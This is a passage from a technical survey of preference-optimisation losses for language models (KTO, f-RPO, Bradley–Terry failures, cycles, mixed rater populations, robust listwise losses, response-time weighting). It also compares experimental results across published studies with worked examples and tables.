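An absolute score normally fails in this setting because the unknown term β · log Z(x) doesn't cancel. KTO avoids this in principle by comparing a response's implicit reward with β · z, the average implicit reward of the responses the policy generates, instead of with the implicit reward of a second response. This average contains the same unknown term, so the term cancels. For the optimal policy in the running example, β · z is 0.329. A's implicit reward is 0.149 above it and B's is 0.851 below, and their true rewards differ from the policy's average true reward of 1.851 by the same amounts.

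The practical version loses this property. Sampling from the policy is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and average the log-ratios. They use this average, or zero if it is negative, as the reference point for the whole batch. A shared reference point can't cancel a term that differs from prompt to prompt, so the practical loss assumes that implicit rewards are comparable across prompts. DPO does not require this assumption.

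KTO makes a response more likely if the total weight of its desirable labels exceeds that of its undesirable ones. This requires approval from more than half of raters when the weights λ_D and λ_U are equal, and from more than 40% when λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times that of undesirable ones. For a data set with ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, their recommendation gives a λ_D between 10 and 15 if λ_U = 1. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as well suited to such imbalanced feedback.

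The push has the same bell shape as in the bounded pairwise loss, so it fades for extreme responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this helps with mislabelled data but warn that KTO may also ignore difficult examples it needs to learn. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

They also prove that when raters disagree, DPO's optimal policy can favour the minority's choice if the reference policy strongly prefers it, whereas a KTO update with equal weights makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. DPO's behaviour here reflects the same KL compromise as in the pair with a log-ratio of −12, and it is a fault only if a majority should always override the reference policy.

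Ethayarajh and colleagues train KTO on pairs by labeling every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, a method they call naive. It labels the loser undesirable even when both answers are excellent. KTO replaces the assumption about how people compare two responses with one about what makes a response acceptable.

### Separating higher-ranked from lower-ranked responses

Haldar and colleagues introduced f-RPO in October 2026. Their method trains the implicit reward to separate two distributions, one of higher-ranked responses and one of lower-ranked responses. To build them from a list of k responses, draw a position i with probability proportional to k − i and put its response in the higher distribution. Then draw a lower position j with probability proportional to j − i and put that response in the other. For the ranking A, B, C this gives:

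| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Lower-ranked | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

An *f-divergence* measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by averaging f(P/Q) over Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each choice of f gives a different loss. The two that Haldar and colleagues favour average these terms over the two distributions:

| Divergence | Term for a higher-ranked response | Term for a lower-ranked response |
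|---|---|---|
| Total variation | −σ(r̂) / 2 | σ(r̂) / 2 |
| Reverse KL | exp(−r̂) | r̂ |

With two responses, the total-variation loss is half of σ(r̂_B) − σ(r̂_A). Haldar and colleagues classify KTO as this case, and the match is exact when KTO's weights are equal and its reference point is zero. With the ranking A, B, C, the net pushes on the three responses at the start of training have the proportions 0.667, 0.111 and −0.778, close to ListMLE's 0.667, 0.167 and −0.833.

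The ideal reward depends on the density ratio R, a response's density in the higher distribution divided by its density in the lower one. For lists of two, R is F/(1 − F), where F is the share of responses it outranks. With reverse KL, the ideal reward is log R, which here is the log-odds of outranking a randomly drawn response. A response that outranks 90% of the others gets a reward of log 9 ≈ 2.20. If raters always agree, IPO's reward for the same response is 0.9.

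Under the order-preservation theorem, if one response has a higher utility than another, its ideal implicit reward is at least as high. The theorem requires *rank-favoured weights*, meaning that the ratio of a position's share of the higher distribution to its share of the lower one must not increase down the list. The weights above meet this condition.

"At least as high" allows ties, and total variation produces many. Its ideal reward depends only on whether R is above or below 1, so it splits responses into two groups without ordering them within each group. For the policy itself to respect the order, the theorem also requires β to be at most the ideal reward gap divided by the log-ratio by which the reference policy favours the lower-ranked response. For a gap of 1 and a log-ratio of 12, β can be at most 1/12, the same limit as for ordinary reward maximisation.

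The proof assumes that some policy has exactly the ideal implicit rewards. Because a policy's probabilities add up to one, exp(r̂/β) must average 1 under the reference policy. For reverse KL with lists of two and responses drawn from the reference policy, the ideal rewards make that average infinite for every β up to 1, so no such policy exists at the β of 0.1 that Haldar and colleagues used.

Reverse KL has another weakness when each prompt has only one fixed list, as in their experiments. The last-place response never enters the higher distribution, so its only term is its own reward times a constant. That term has no lower bound, and training keeps pushing the response down equally hard however low its reward gets, much like the unweighted objective that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. Total variation avoids this because its sigmoid flattens out.

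f-RPO needs no formula for the probability of a ranking, but it makes a stricter assumption about raters than Bradley–Terry does. It posits a single utility for each response, and the response with the higher utility always ranks higher. The only randomness is in which responses end up in the list. To get such data, Haldar and colleagues ranked five responses per prompt with a reward model and kept only lists in which neighbouring scores differed by at least 0.5. Of 3,854 complete lists, 2,279 passed. Human raters who split 60 to 40 on a pair have no place in this model, since one of the two groups would simply be wrong.

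## When human judgements break the assumption

The derivations so far assume a rule about choices and get a loss from it. Real comparisons may not follow that rule, so Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead. They prove that Bradley–Terry fits a set of choices if and only if each response can be given a positive weight, as in Luce's rule, so that the odds on every pair in the data equal the ratio of the two weights. Winners and losers from two independent sources always meet this condition, and any choice probabilities that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from two such sources.

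Pukdee and colleagues take this as a warning to developers who produce the winning response by editing the losing one, since the two are then far from independent. However, if nobody compares the two responses with any others, some pair of rewards always fits them. The more certain problem is that isolated pairs provide no information about how responses from different pairs compare.

When the condition fails, the fit is a projection: training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. The reason is that if a share p of raters prefer A to B and the model predicts a share q, the average logistic loss on that pair is

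−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the votes, is what remains even with a perfect prediction, so training can only reduce the KL term.

When choices do not follow Bradley–Terry, more data does not remove the remaining error in the predicted probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial data sets with the same projection, only one of which followed Bradley–Terry. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the same target for both. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the data set that followed the model and 6.6 on the other.

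### Margins and connections

A fitted reward orders two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the difference between their rewards is smaller than the true difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. The error depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses. Connectivity is low when two reward functions agree on nearly every pair that raters saw but disagree on the responses a developer wants to test.

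Suppose A, B and C are about equally good and a developer collects N judgements. Splitting them evenly between A–B and B–C gives the estimated gap between A and C a variance of 16/N. Spreading them evenly over all three pairs halves that variance to 8/N without changing the precision for A–B. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, choosing only very easy or only very hard losers also lowered connectivity, and low connectivity consistently accompanied poor accuracy.

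They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity may explain why it did better than the two safety-oriented sets despite its smaller margins. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, so with four data sets the link between connectivity and accuracy is loose at best.

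### Cycles

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. Every response then wins half its comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when each response's predicted total wins match its actual total, so the three rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, whereas a model free to fit each pair separately would reach 0.611. Training on these votes therefore leaves the policy where it started.

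Unequal sampling can make the fitted rewards favour one option even when raters' preferences favour none overall. If raters compare A with B twice as often as each other pair, the fitted reward of A is 0.32 above B's, with C halfway between. The model predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, but raters prefer C in 70% of those comparisons.

IPO and the hinge loss also give equal rewards when the sampling is even, but the bounded loss of Tang and Feng does not. Without its constant, this loss totals 1.5 over the three pairs when the rewards are equal, but 1.3 when the policy puts A far above B and B far above C, which agrees with two majorities and contradicts the third. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B give the same total of 1.3, so chance or the order of the training data determines which response the policy favours.

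Disagreement between people can produce a cycle, but not one this strong. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so if everyone ranks consistently, the three winning shares can't add up to more than 200%. Here they add up to 210%, so at least some judges must be inconsistent.

*ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models as judges, describes two ways that preferences can form a cycle. Judges may be unable to see the difference between neighbouring responses, and their small errors then add up to a cycle. Or they may weigh several qualities at once. Suppose three responses rank A > B > C for accuracy, B > C > A for tone and C > A > B for brevity. A judge who prefers whichever response wins on two of the three qualities will pick A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

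A single ranking can't contain a cycle, so listwise losses encounter cycles only when rankings conflict. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The contrastive loss, ListMLE and the all-pairs loss all give A, B and C equal rewards. *LiPO*'s labels, which are average winning probabilities, are all 0.5, so its LambdaRank loss has no pairs to train on.

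### Mixed populations

Suppose half the raters have a reward gap of 3 in favour of A and half have a gap of 1 in favour of B. A gets 95.3% of the votes in the first group and 26.9% in the second, or 61.1% overall. The log-odds of 61.1% are 0.45, so Bradley–Terry fits a gap of 0.45, although the mean gap is 1. The fit underweights strong preferences because the sigmoid flattens for large gaps.

The fit can even have the wrong sign. If 30% of raters have a gap of 5 in favour of A and 70% have a gap of 1 in favour of B, the mean gap favours A by 0.8. But A gets only 48.6% of the votes, so the fitted gap is −0.05.

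Every loss computed only from choices has this problem, because a population in which everyone has a gap of 0.45 would produce the same 61.1%. Annotators can disagree without breaking the assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who each choose consistently according to a personal bias, as long as those biases follow a suitable distribution, which the biases of two opposed camps do not.

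With three or more responses, a mixed population also makes the losses disagree about which response is best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof that a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes each gets against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this rule favours broad acceptability over depth of support. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

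| Loss | Fitted reward of A minus B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.41 | A |
| DPO on all pairs | −0.31 | B |
| IPO on all pairs | −0.07 | B |
| ListMLE | −0.49 | B |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, and the contrastive loss, which uses only first choices, ranks A first. The other three losses rank B first, which nobody ranks last. All four losses would produce the same order if the rankings followed the Plackett–Luce model. Here, choosing a loss amounts to choosing a voting rule, which a developer may do without noticing.

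### Near-duplicates

Under Luce's rule, also called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. If we add an exact copy of A to the running example, the softmax gives each copy a probability of 0.400 and lowers B's from 0.245 to 0.147. A rater who sees the copies as one option would choose B as often as before and split A's original 0.665 between the copies.

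This rater picks A first with probability only 0.333 and B with probability 0.245, so the contrastive loss fits a gap of 1 − log 2, or 0.31, between them. ListMLE overestimates the gap at about 1.32, because the copies are always adjacent in the ranking, so whenever one is chosen first the other is chosen second. Pairwise DPO still fits a gap of 1, because the copy doesn't change how often A beats B.

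But near-copies do affect pairwise losses. Two versions of the same answer differ in only a few details, and a rater who compares just those details may choose quite consistently. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. For versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the models' overall scores implied. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one model generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

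Votes comparing two versions of a model also ended in ties more often (44%) than votes comparing unrelated models (35%). Many developers drop ties, which hides this part of the pattern.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested Luce's rule itself by having language models choose among three answers. Pooled over prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, with a shift in log-odds of 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within a single prompt, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four models. For comparison, a rater who treats exact copies as one option shifts the log-odds between A and B by 0.69.

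This evidence concerns whole models rather than single responses, and Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that it extends to reward models. This is plausible because preference data often mix pairs of responses sampled from one policy, which tend to be similar, with pairs whose responses come from different models.

### How common the failures are

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. In 24% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. This is an upper limit on the share of pairs that reflect groups with opposing preferences, because raters who fit the Bradley–Terry model also disagree when two responses have similar rewards.

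Cycles in human judgements of single responses are much harder to measure, because most data sets have one label per pair and do not include all three pairs from a set of three responses. Detecting even the 70% cycle above with 80% reliability would take about 17 judgements of each pair, and a 55% cycle would take about 260.

The best available evidence is indirect. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic pattern in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise. Those votes come from many different prompts, so a cycle between three models may only mean that they are good at different things. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices were too intransitive to fit any statistical model that gives each item one score plus independent noise (p < 0.01 for every combination of language model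 and data set). This matters for preference learning because many labels now come from language models.

Majority cycles are less alarming than some theoretical results suggest. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more labellers, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. One version of the theorem assumes that each labeller draws a ranking from the same Plackett–Luce model. The underlying preferences then contain no cycle, and the cycles arise because a few labellers are a small sample. In the running example, three such labellers would produce a cycle about 1.1% of the time.

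### A separate model for each group

If the trouble is a mixed population, a developer can fit several reward functions and let the data decide which rater belongs to which. A *mixture of Plackett–Luce models* with k groups gives a ranking the probability

P(ranking) = α₁ · P₁(ranking) + ... + α_k · P_k(ranking)

where α_c is the share of raters in group c and P_c is the Plackett–Luce probability under that group's rewards. Training alternates between estimating how likely each ranking is to come from each group and updating the groups' models with those estimates as weights.

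Short rankings can't identify the groups. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal-sized groups, which rank four responses A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C. Two other equal-sized groups, with the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, would produce exactly the same data for every set of two or three responses. Only rankings of all four can distinguish the two cases. More generally, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can't identify k groups, so pairs alone can't identify even two.

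MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them, unranked, below the ones people judged. In a check with trained ranking models, more than 81% of the generated responses scored below the originals. Li and colleagues prove that such longer lists can make the groups identifiable, but their proof assumes that any response could take a top place, and MoPLEx always puts the generated ones last. Nobody judged the generated responses, so they add no new information about people, and the experimental results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

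Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on UltraFeedback prompts where rankings by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness differed, using each criterion to represent one group. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right group, while earlier mixtures of Bradley–Terry models assigned about 27% correctly, hardly better than guessing. MoPLEx also ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.5% for the same method with one Plackett–Luce model and 58.2% for DPO.

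Part of this advantage may be hard to use in practice, because accuracy was measured using the model for each ranking's assigned group, and that assignment depends on the ranking itself. A chatbot would have to know a new user's group before seeing any of that user's choices. The developer also has to choose the number of groups and train a set of adapter weights for each. Full training with 12 groups ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU when prompts had more than 20 responses. MoPLEx avoids this by running the network on a few responses and approximating the others' scores, which cut memory use to as little as a third.

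### Distrusting the ranking

Sometimes the ranking is simply wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train against an imagined adversary who may replace the observed ranking with probability ρ. Their loss is

(1 − ρ) · L(observed ranking) + ρ · L(worst ranking)

where L is the ListMLE loss. The worst ranking is always the policy's own order reversed, from lowest implicit reward to highest, so finding it takes one sort instead of a search through every possible order.

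With two responses and ρ = 0.05, labels that all favour A produce a gap of log 19, or 2.94, instead of one that grows forever. If 73.1% of labels favour A, the gap is 0.82 instead of 1. A majority below 52.6% produces no gap. The loss is conservative by design, so it underestimates gaps even when the labels are perfect.

Wu and colleagues corrupted UltraFeedback rankings of four responses in two ways. One swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower response to first place. They then compared each model's order with clean rankings, using Kendall's tau as a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For Qwen3-8B:

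| Training rankings | ListMLE | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with a close pair swapped | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 40% with a wrong winner | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All with a wrong winner | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The gains from ρ = 0.05 are small except when every ranking has the wrong winner, a situation no developer should be in. With ρ = 0.10, the method did worse than plain ListMLE in every row, so a developer who can't tune ρ on clean data might lose more performance than the method can add. The method also assumes that errors are accidental. If two groups of raters really want different things, or if raters share a bias, there is no correct ranking behind the noise for the method to preserve.

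When particular pairs are in doubt, a developer can leave them unordered. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort responses into levels and contrast each response only with those on lower levels. The method needs an order without cycles, so someone must first break any cycles.

### Response times

A choice doesn't reveal how strongly a rater felt about it, but the time it took might. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, evidence for A or B accumulates as a random walk whose average drift v is the rater's own reward gap. The rater chooses A if the total reaches b first, or B if it reaches −b first. If we ignore the response time, the rater chooses A with probability σ(2bv), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

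In the mixed population with gaps of 3 and −1, setting b to 0.5 makes A's winning probability σ(v). The average response time is (b / v) · tanh(bv), which is 0.151 for the first group and 0.231 for the second, so raters with the stronger preference take about a third less time to answer. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted votes average to the true mean gap. Fast votes get the most weight. They estimate b from the fastest responses and need only one anonymous choice per rater.

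Their test on real people used choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The target was the average preference of 98 participants. The estimate that used response times reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to that target, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both are close to the target, so this is weak evidence that response times give a practical advantage. The theory also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, that is, that they share the same b. When raters compare two long answers, most of their time goes to reading, which the basic model leaves out, though an appendix discusses an adjustment.

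*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster choices by the same annotator usually reflect stronger preferences. It ranks an annotator's comparisons by speed and applies a Plackett–Luce loss to the reward gaps, with a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of the list. A list with one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

On simulated data, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. On MultiPref, a data set of human judgements of chatbot answers, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these times also included other work, since annotators had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Using the level of agreement among four annotators to rank comparisons worked better, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Asking annotators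 whether a preference was clear or slight raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, whereas response times can be recorded without collecting extra labels. Agreement also can't recover the mean gap in a mixed population, because it reflects only how the votes split.

### Giving up the single reward

A *general preference model* predicts the probability that A beats B from both responses together and never assigns either a reward. A simple version gives each response a two-dimensional vector and sets the log-odds to a cross product:

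log-odds(A beats B) = a₁ · b₂ − a₂ · b₁

Three vectors of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle exactly. But no fourth vector can beat all three, because a vector beats only those within 180 degrees of it in one direction, and the three vectors of a cycle never all fit within 180 degrees.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) demonstrates this limit in an experiment. The data contained one response that beat three others, and those three formed a cycle. Models first reached 75% accuracy by learning the three pairs that included the dominant response and guessing the other three. The other models then learned the cycle, but the two-dimensional model did not. A model that combined an ordinary score with a separate cyclic part learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. The cycles were artificial, built by judging each pair on a different quality, so the result doesn't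 show that real data need such a model. Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted new Chatbot Arena votes hardly better than single scores did.

Without a reward to maximise, training needs a different objective. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is the same equilibrium that self-play with IPO seeks. For the 70% cycle, this policy gives each response a probability of a third. DPO with a uniform reference policy gives the same probabilities, but only because training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

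In a mixed population, the Nash policy favours the majority's preference. If there are only two responses and 61.1% of votes go to A, it always answers A, and the other 38.9% get the response they like less. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that drawing several answers from such a policy doesn't help, because they are all A. They prove that a game with k + 1 players instead of two yields a policy whose k samples include one the user prefers to a rival's answer with probability at least k/(k + 1). That is two thirds for two samples and three quarters for three. This theoretical guarantee assumes that the user, or a second model acting for the user, picks the best sample.

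### When the right order is enough

For some uses, the reward only has to put responses in the right order. If a developer samples 16 answers and shows the one with the highest reward, for example, a fitted gap of 0.45 is as good as the true mean of 1.

Policy training also depends on the reward gaps. With β = 0.5, a uniform reference policy and two responses, a gap of 1 gives the better response a probability of 0.881, and a gap of 0.45 gives it 0.711. Lowering β to 0.225 would raise the second probability to 0.881, but it would make the policy favour the better response too strongly on a prompt where all raters have a gap of 1.

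Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the gaps between rewards also matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action leads to A 60% of the time and to C otherwise, while a safe alternative always leads to B. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the risky action has an expected reward of 1.2 and is the better choice. If the reward for B is 1.5 instead, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but the safe alternative is better.

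The fitted rewards can also be in the wrong order, even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. Xing assumes that raters notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds equal the true reward gap times an attention factor that varies from pair to pair. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose C's flaws are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. With C fixed at zero, Bradley–Terry fits rewards of 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which ranks B above A although most raters prefer A to B.

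When raters split evenly on a pair of responses, the two may be close in quality, or they may differ in a way that few raters noticed. Xing proves that choices alone can't distinguish these cases. Even when the attention factor is known, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of that factor. A difference that gets a tenth of the attention takes about a hundred times as many labels.

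## What head-to-head experiments show

A fair test of two losses keeps the prompts, responses, labels and amount of training the same and changes only the loss. Few published comparisons do this. Often the listwise loss is trained on more responses per prompt than the pairwise one, so a better result could come from the loss or from the extra responses.

### Eight responses for every loss

The 2024 experiment in *LiPO* is still one of the cleaner ones. Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dialogue data. They sampled eight responses per prompt from the fine-tuned starting model and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which they had trained on human comparisons. Every loss used all eight responses, and the pairwise losses used every pair. PaLM 2, a Google language model,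 then judged each trained policy's answers against the target texts from fine-tuning:

| Loss | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy on each label | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax with graded targets | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Logistic, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE | 67.1% | 43.3% |
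| LambdaRank | 68.3% | 47.9% |

ListMLE did no better than the logistic loss on all pairs. LambdaRank beat the logistic loss by 1.2 points on summaries and 3.1 points on dialogue. The 95% confidence intervals, about one point either way, overlap on summaries but not on dialogue. When the reward model was used as the judge, LambdaRank's leads were 2.1 points on summaries and 1.5 on dialogue. That measure is less independent, because the same reward model was used to label the data and pick the best checkpoint of each run.

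The first two losses compare each implicit reward with a fixed label, so the unknown term β · log Z(x) doesn't cancel. They trail the logistic loss by 18 to 27 points, as expected from the derivation.

Liu and colleagues also showed crowd workers three answers side by side, each from a model trained with a different loss, and asked them to pick the best. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. For summaries, LambdaRank won 40% of the time, the all-pairs logistic loss 19% and ListMLE 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The remaining items had no winner. Average quality ratings in the same order, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 for summaries and 3.72, 3.66 and 3.66 for dialogue.

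This is the most direct evidence that LambdaRank's weights help, and on summaries it is stronger than the machine judge's 1.2 points suggest. But the human results have no confidence intervals. Workers also rated summaries from ListMLE slightly higher than those from the logistic loss but chose them less often, so I would not read much into the smaller differences.

Another test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which people had ranked the replies. With about 2,600 training prompts and three ranked replies for each, the win rates were 27.1% for LambdaRank, 25.5% for the logistic loss and 23.5% for ListMLE. There were only 155 test prompts, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is five or six prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

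### Four responses against two

Jin and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on losses that use a list. They trained Gemma2-2b-it and Mistral-7b-it, two small instruction-tuned models, on UltraFeedback prompts for three rounds. In each round the current policy wrote new responses and a reward model ranked them. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two different judges:

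| Loss | Gemma, GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma, Llama 3 70B | Mistral, GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.4% | 47.0% | 21.1% | 27.0% |
| Pairwise | 41.4% | 55.1% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive | 43.4% | 60.4% | 38.4% | 52.0% |
| ListMLE | 49.8% | 63.1% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
| All pairs | 43.8% | 58.7% | 40.3% | 52.0% |

They conclude that contrastive losses generally beat pairwise ones and that listwise losses generally beat both. But the pairwise runs used two responses per prompt, while all the others used four. Using more responses gives more comparisons and, on average, a better top response. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of two responses averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.03. The models trained with four responses per prompt therefore had better text to imitate.

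The loss in the last row is unweighted, and each of its pairs follows the same Bradley–Terry rule as DPO. It beat the pairwise runs by 2.4 points on Gemma and 3.9 on Mistral, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Because the assumption about how raters choose is the same, this lead must come from the additional responses and pairs, or from chance.

In another experiment, they kept the pairwise loss on Gemma but added responses from earlier rounds, so each pair was the best and worst of a larger pool. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the raw win rate rose from 66.6% to 72.5%, just above the 72.4% that the contrastive loss reached with four fresh responses. But the length-controlled win rate rose only from 55.1% to 56.0%, well short of the contrastive loss's 60.4%. Better data can therefore account for the contrastive loss's lead in raw win rate, but not obviously for its lead in length-controlled win rate.

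The best-performing loss also varies across combinations of model and judge. ListMLE leads by six points on Gemma with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but comes last on Mistral with Llama 3 70B as judge, behind even the pairwise loss. On MixEval-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, the contrastive loss scored slightly below the pairwise loss for Gemma (33.2% against 33.8%) and above it for Mistral (43.4% against 41.1%).

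Changing the reward model reorders the losses as well. In their main experiment Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and trained two versions of Mistral 7B with each of two reward models, LLM-Blender and the stronger FsfairX. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Loss | Base, LLM-Blender | Base, FsfairX | Instruct, LLM-Blender | Instruct, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 31.6% | 41.5% | 32.7% | 43.0% |
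| All pairs | 34.9% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| ListMLE | 31.1% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 39.6% |

The all-pairs loss is ahead with LLM-Blender, and the contrastive loss is ahead with FsfairX. The contrastive runs compared the best response with the worst three, while runs with the other two losses used the best two and the worst two, so even the runs for these three losses did not train on the same responses.

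### Why softmax lost in one study and won in the other

The softmax loss that did badly in *LiPO* differs from the contrastive loss that did well for Jin and colleagues. The contrastive loss assigns the whole target to the winning response, while the *LiPO* loss divides it among all the responses in proportion to their graded labels.

Those labels are average winning probabilities. For eight responses they add up to 4, and a response that beats all the others has a label of 0.9375. Its target is then 0.234, not far above the 0.125 at which training starts. Fitting these targets puts the best and worst responses at most log 15, or 2.71, apart in implicit reward. On the same list, the hinge loss reaches zero only when neighbouring responses are at least 1 apart, or 7 from top to bottom. The logistic loss and ListMLE, when fitted to one fixed order, set no limit on the gap. In the running example,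 the *LiPO* targets would produce gaps of 0.34 and 0.52 where the true gaps are 1 and 1. This softmax loss probably did badly because its targets require only small reward gaps.

Liu and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that softmax losses work best when only a few items in a list are relevant, as with clicks on search results, whereas responses sampled from one model are all plausible.

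The pairwise baselines also differed. The pairwise loss in *LiPO* used all eight responses and was hard to beat, while the one in the other study used two. Neither experiment compares a single-winner contrastive loss with a pairwise loss that uses the same responses.

### The same samples, several choice rules

Tang and Feng come closer to such a comparison. They sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked them with a reward model. The pairwise losses used the best and worst of the five. "Bounded" is the sigmoid loss that they derive from a Mallows model, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the first three columns of results:

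| Loss | Responses used | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| SimPO | Best and worst | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Bounded | Best and worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Contrastive | Best against four | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two in order | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
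| Bounded | Top two in order | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The DPO and pairwise bounded-loss models were trained on identical pairs, so only the loss can explain the difference between them. The bounded loss beats DPO by 8.5 points on raw win rate but trails it by 1.9 points on length-controlled win rate. The contrastive loss's lead similarly shrinks from 7.8 points to 0.1 when length is controlled. Most of the improvement in raw win rate seems to come from longer answers, or at least from something correlated with length.

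The choice of judge matters here too. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, every new loss beat DPO on Arena-Hard by at least 3 points. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the contrastive, Plackett–Luce and top-two bounded losses scored slightly below DPO. Only the pairwise bounded loss scored higher, by 1.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

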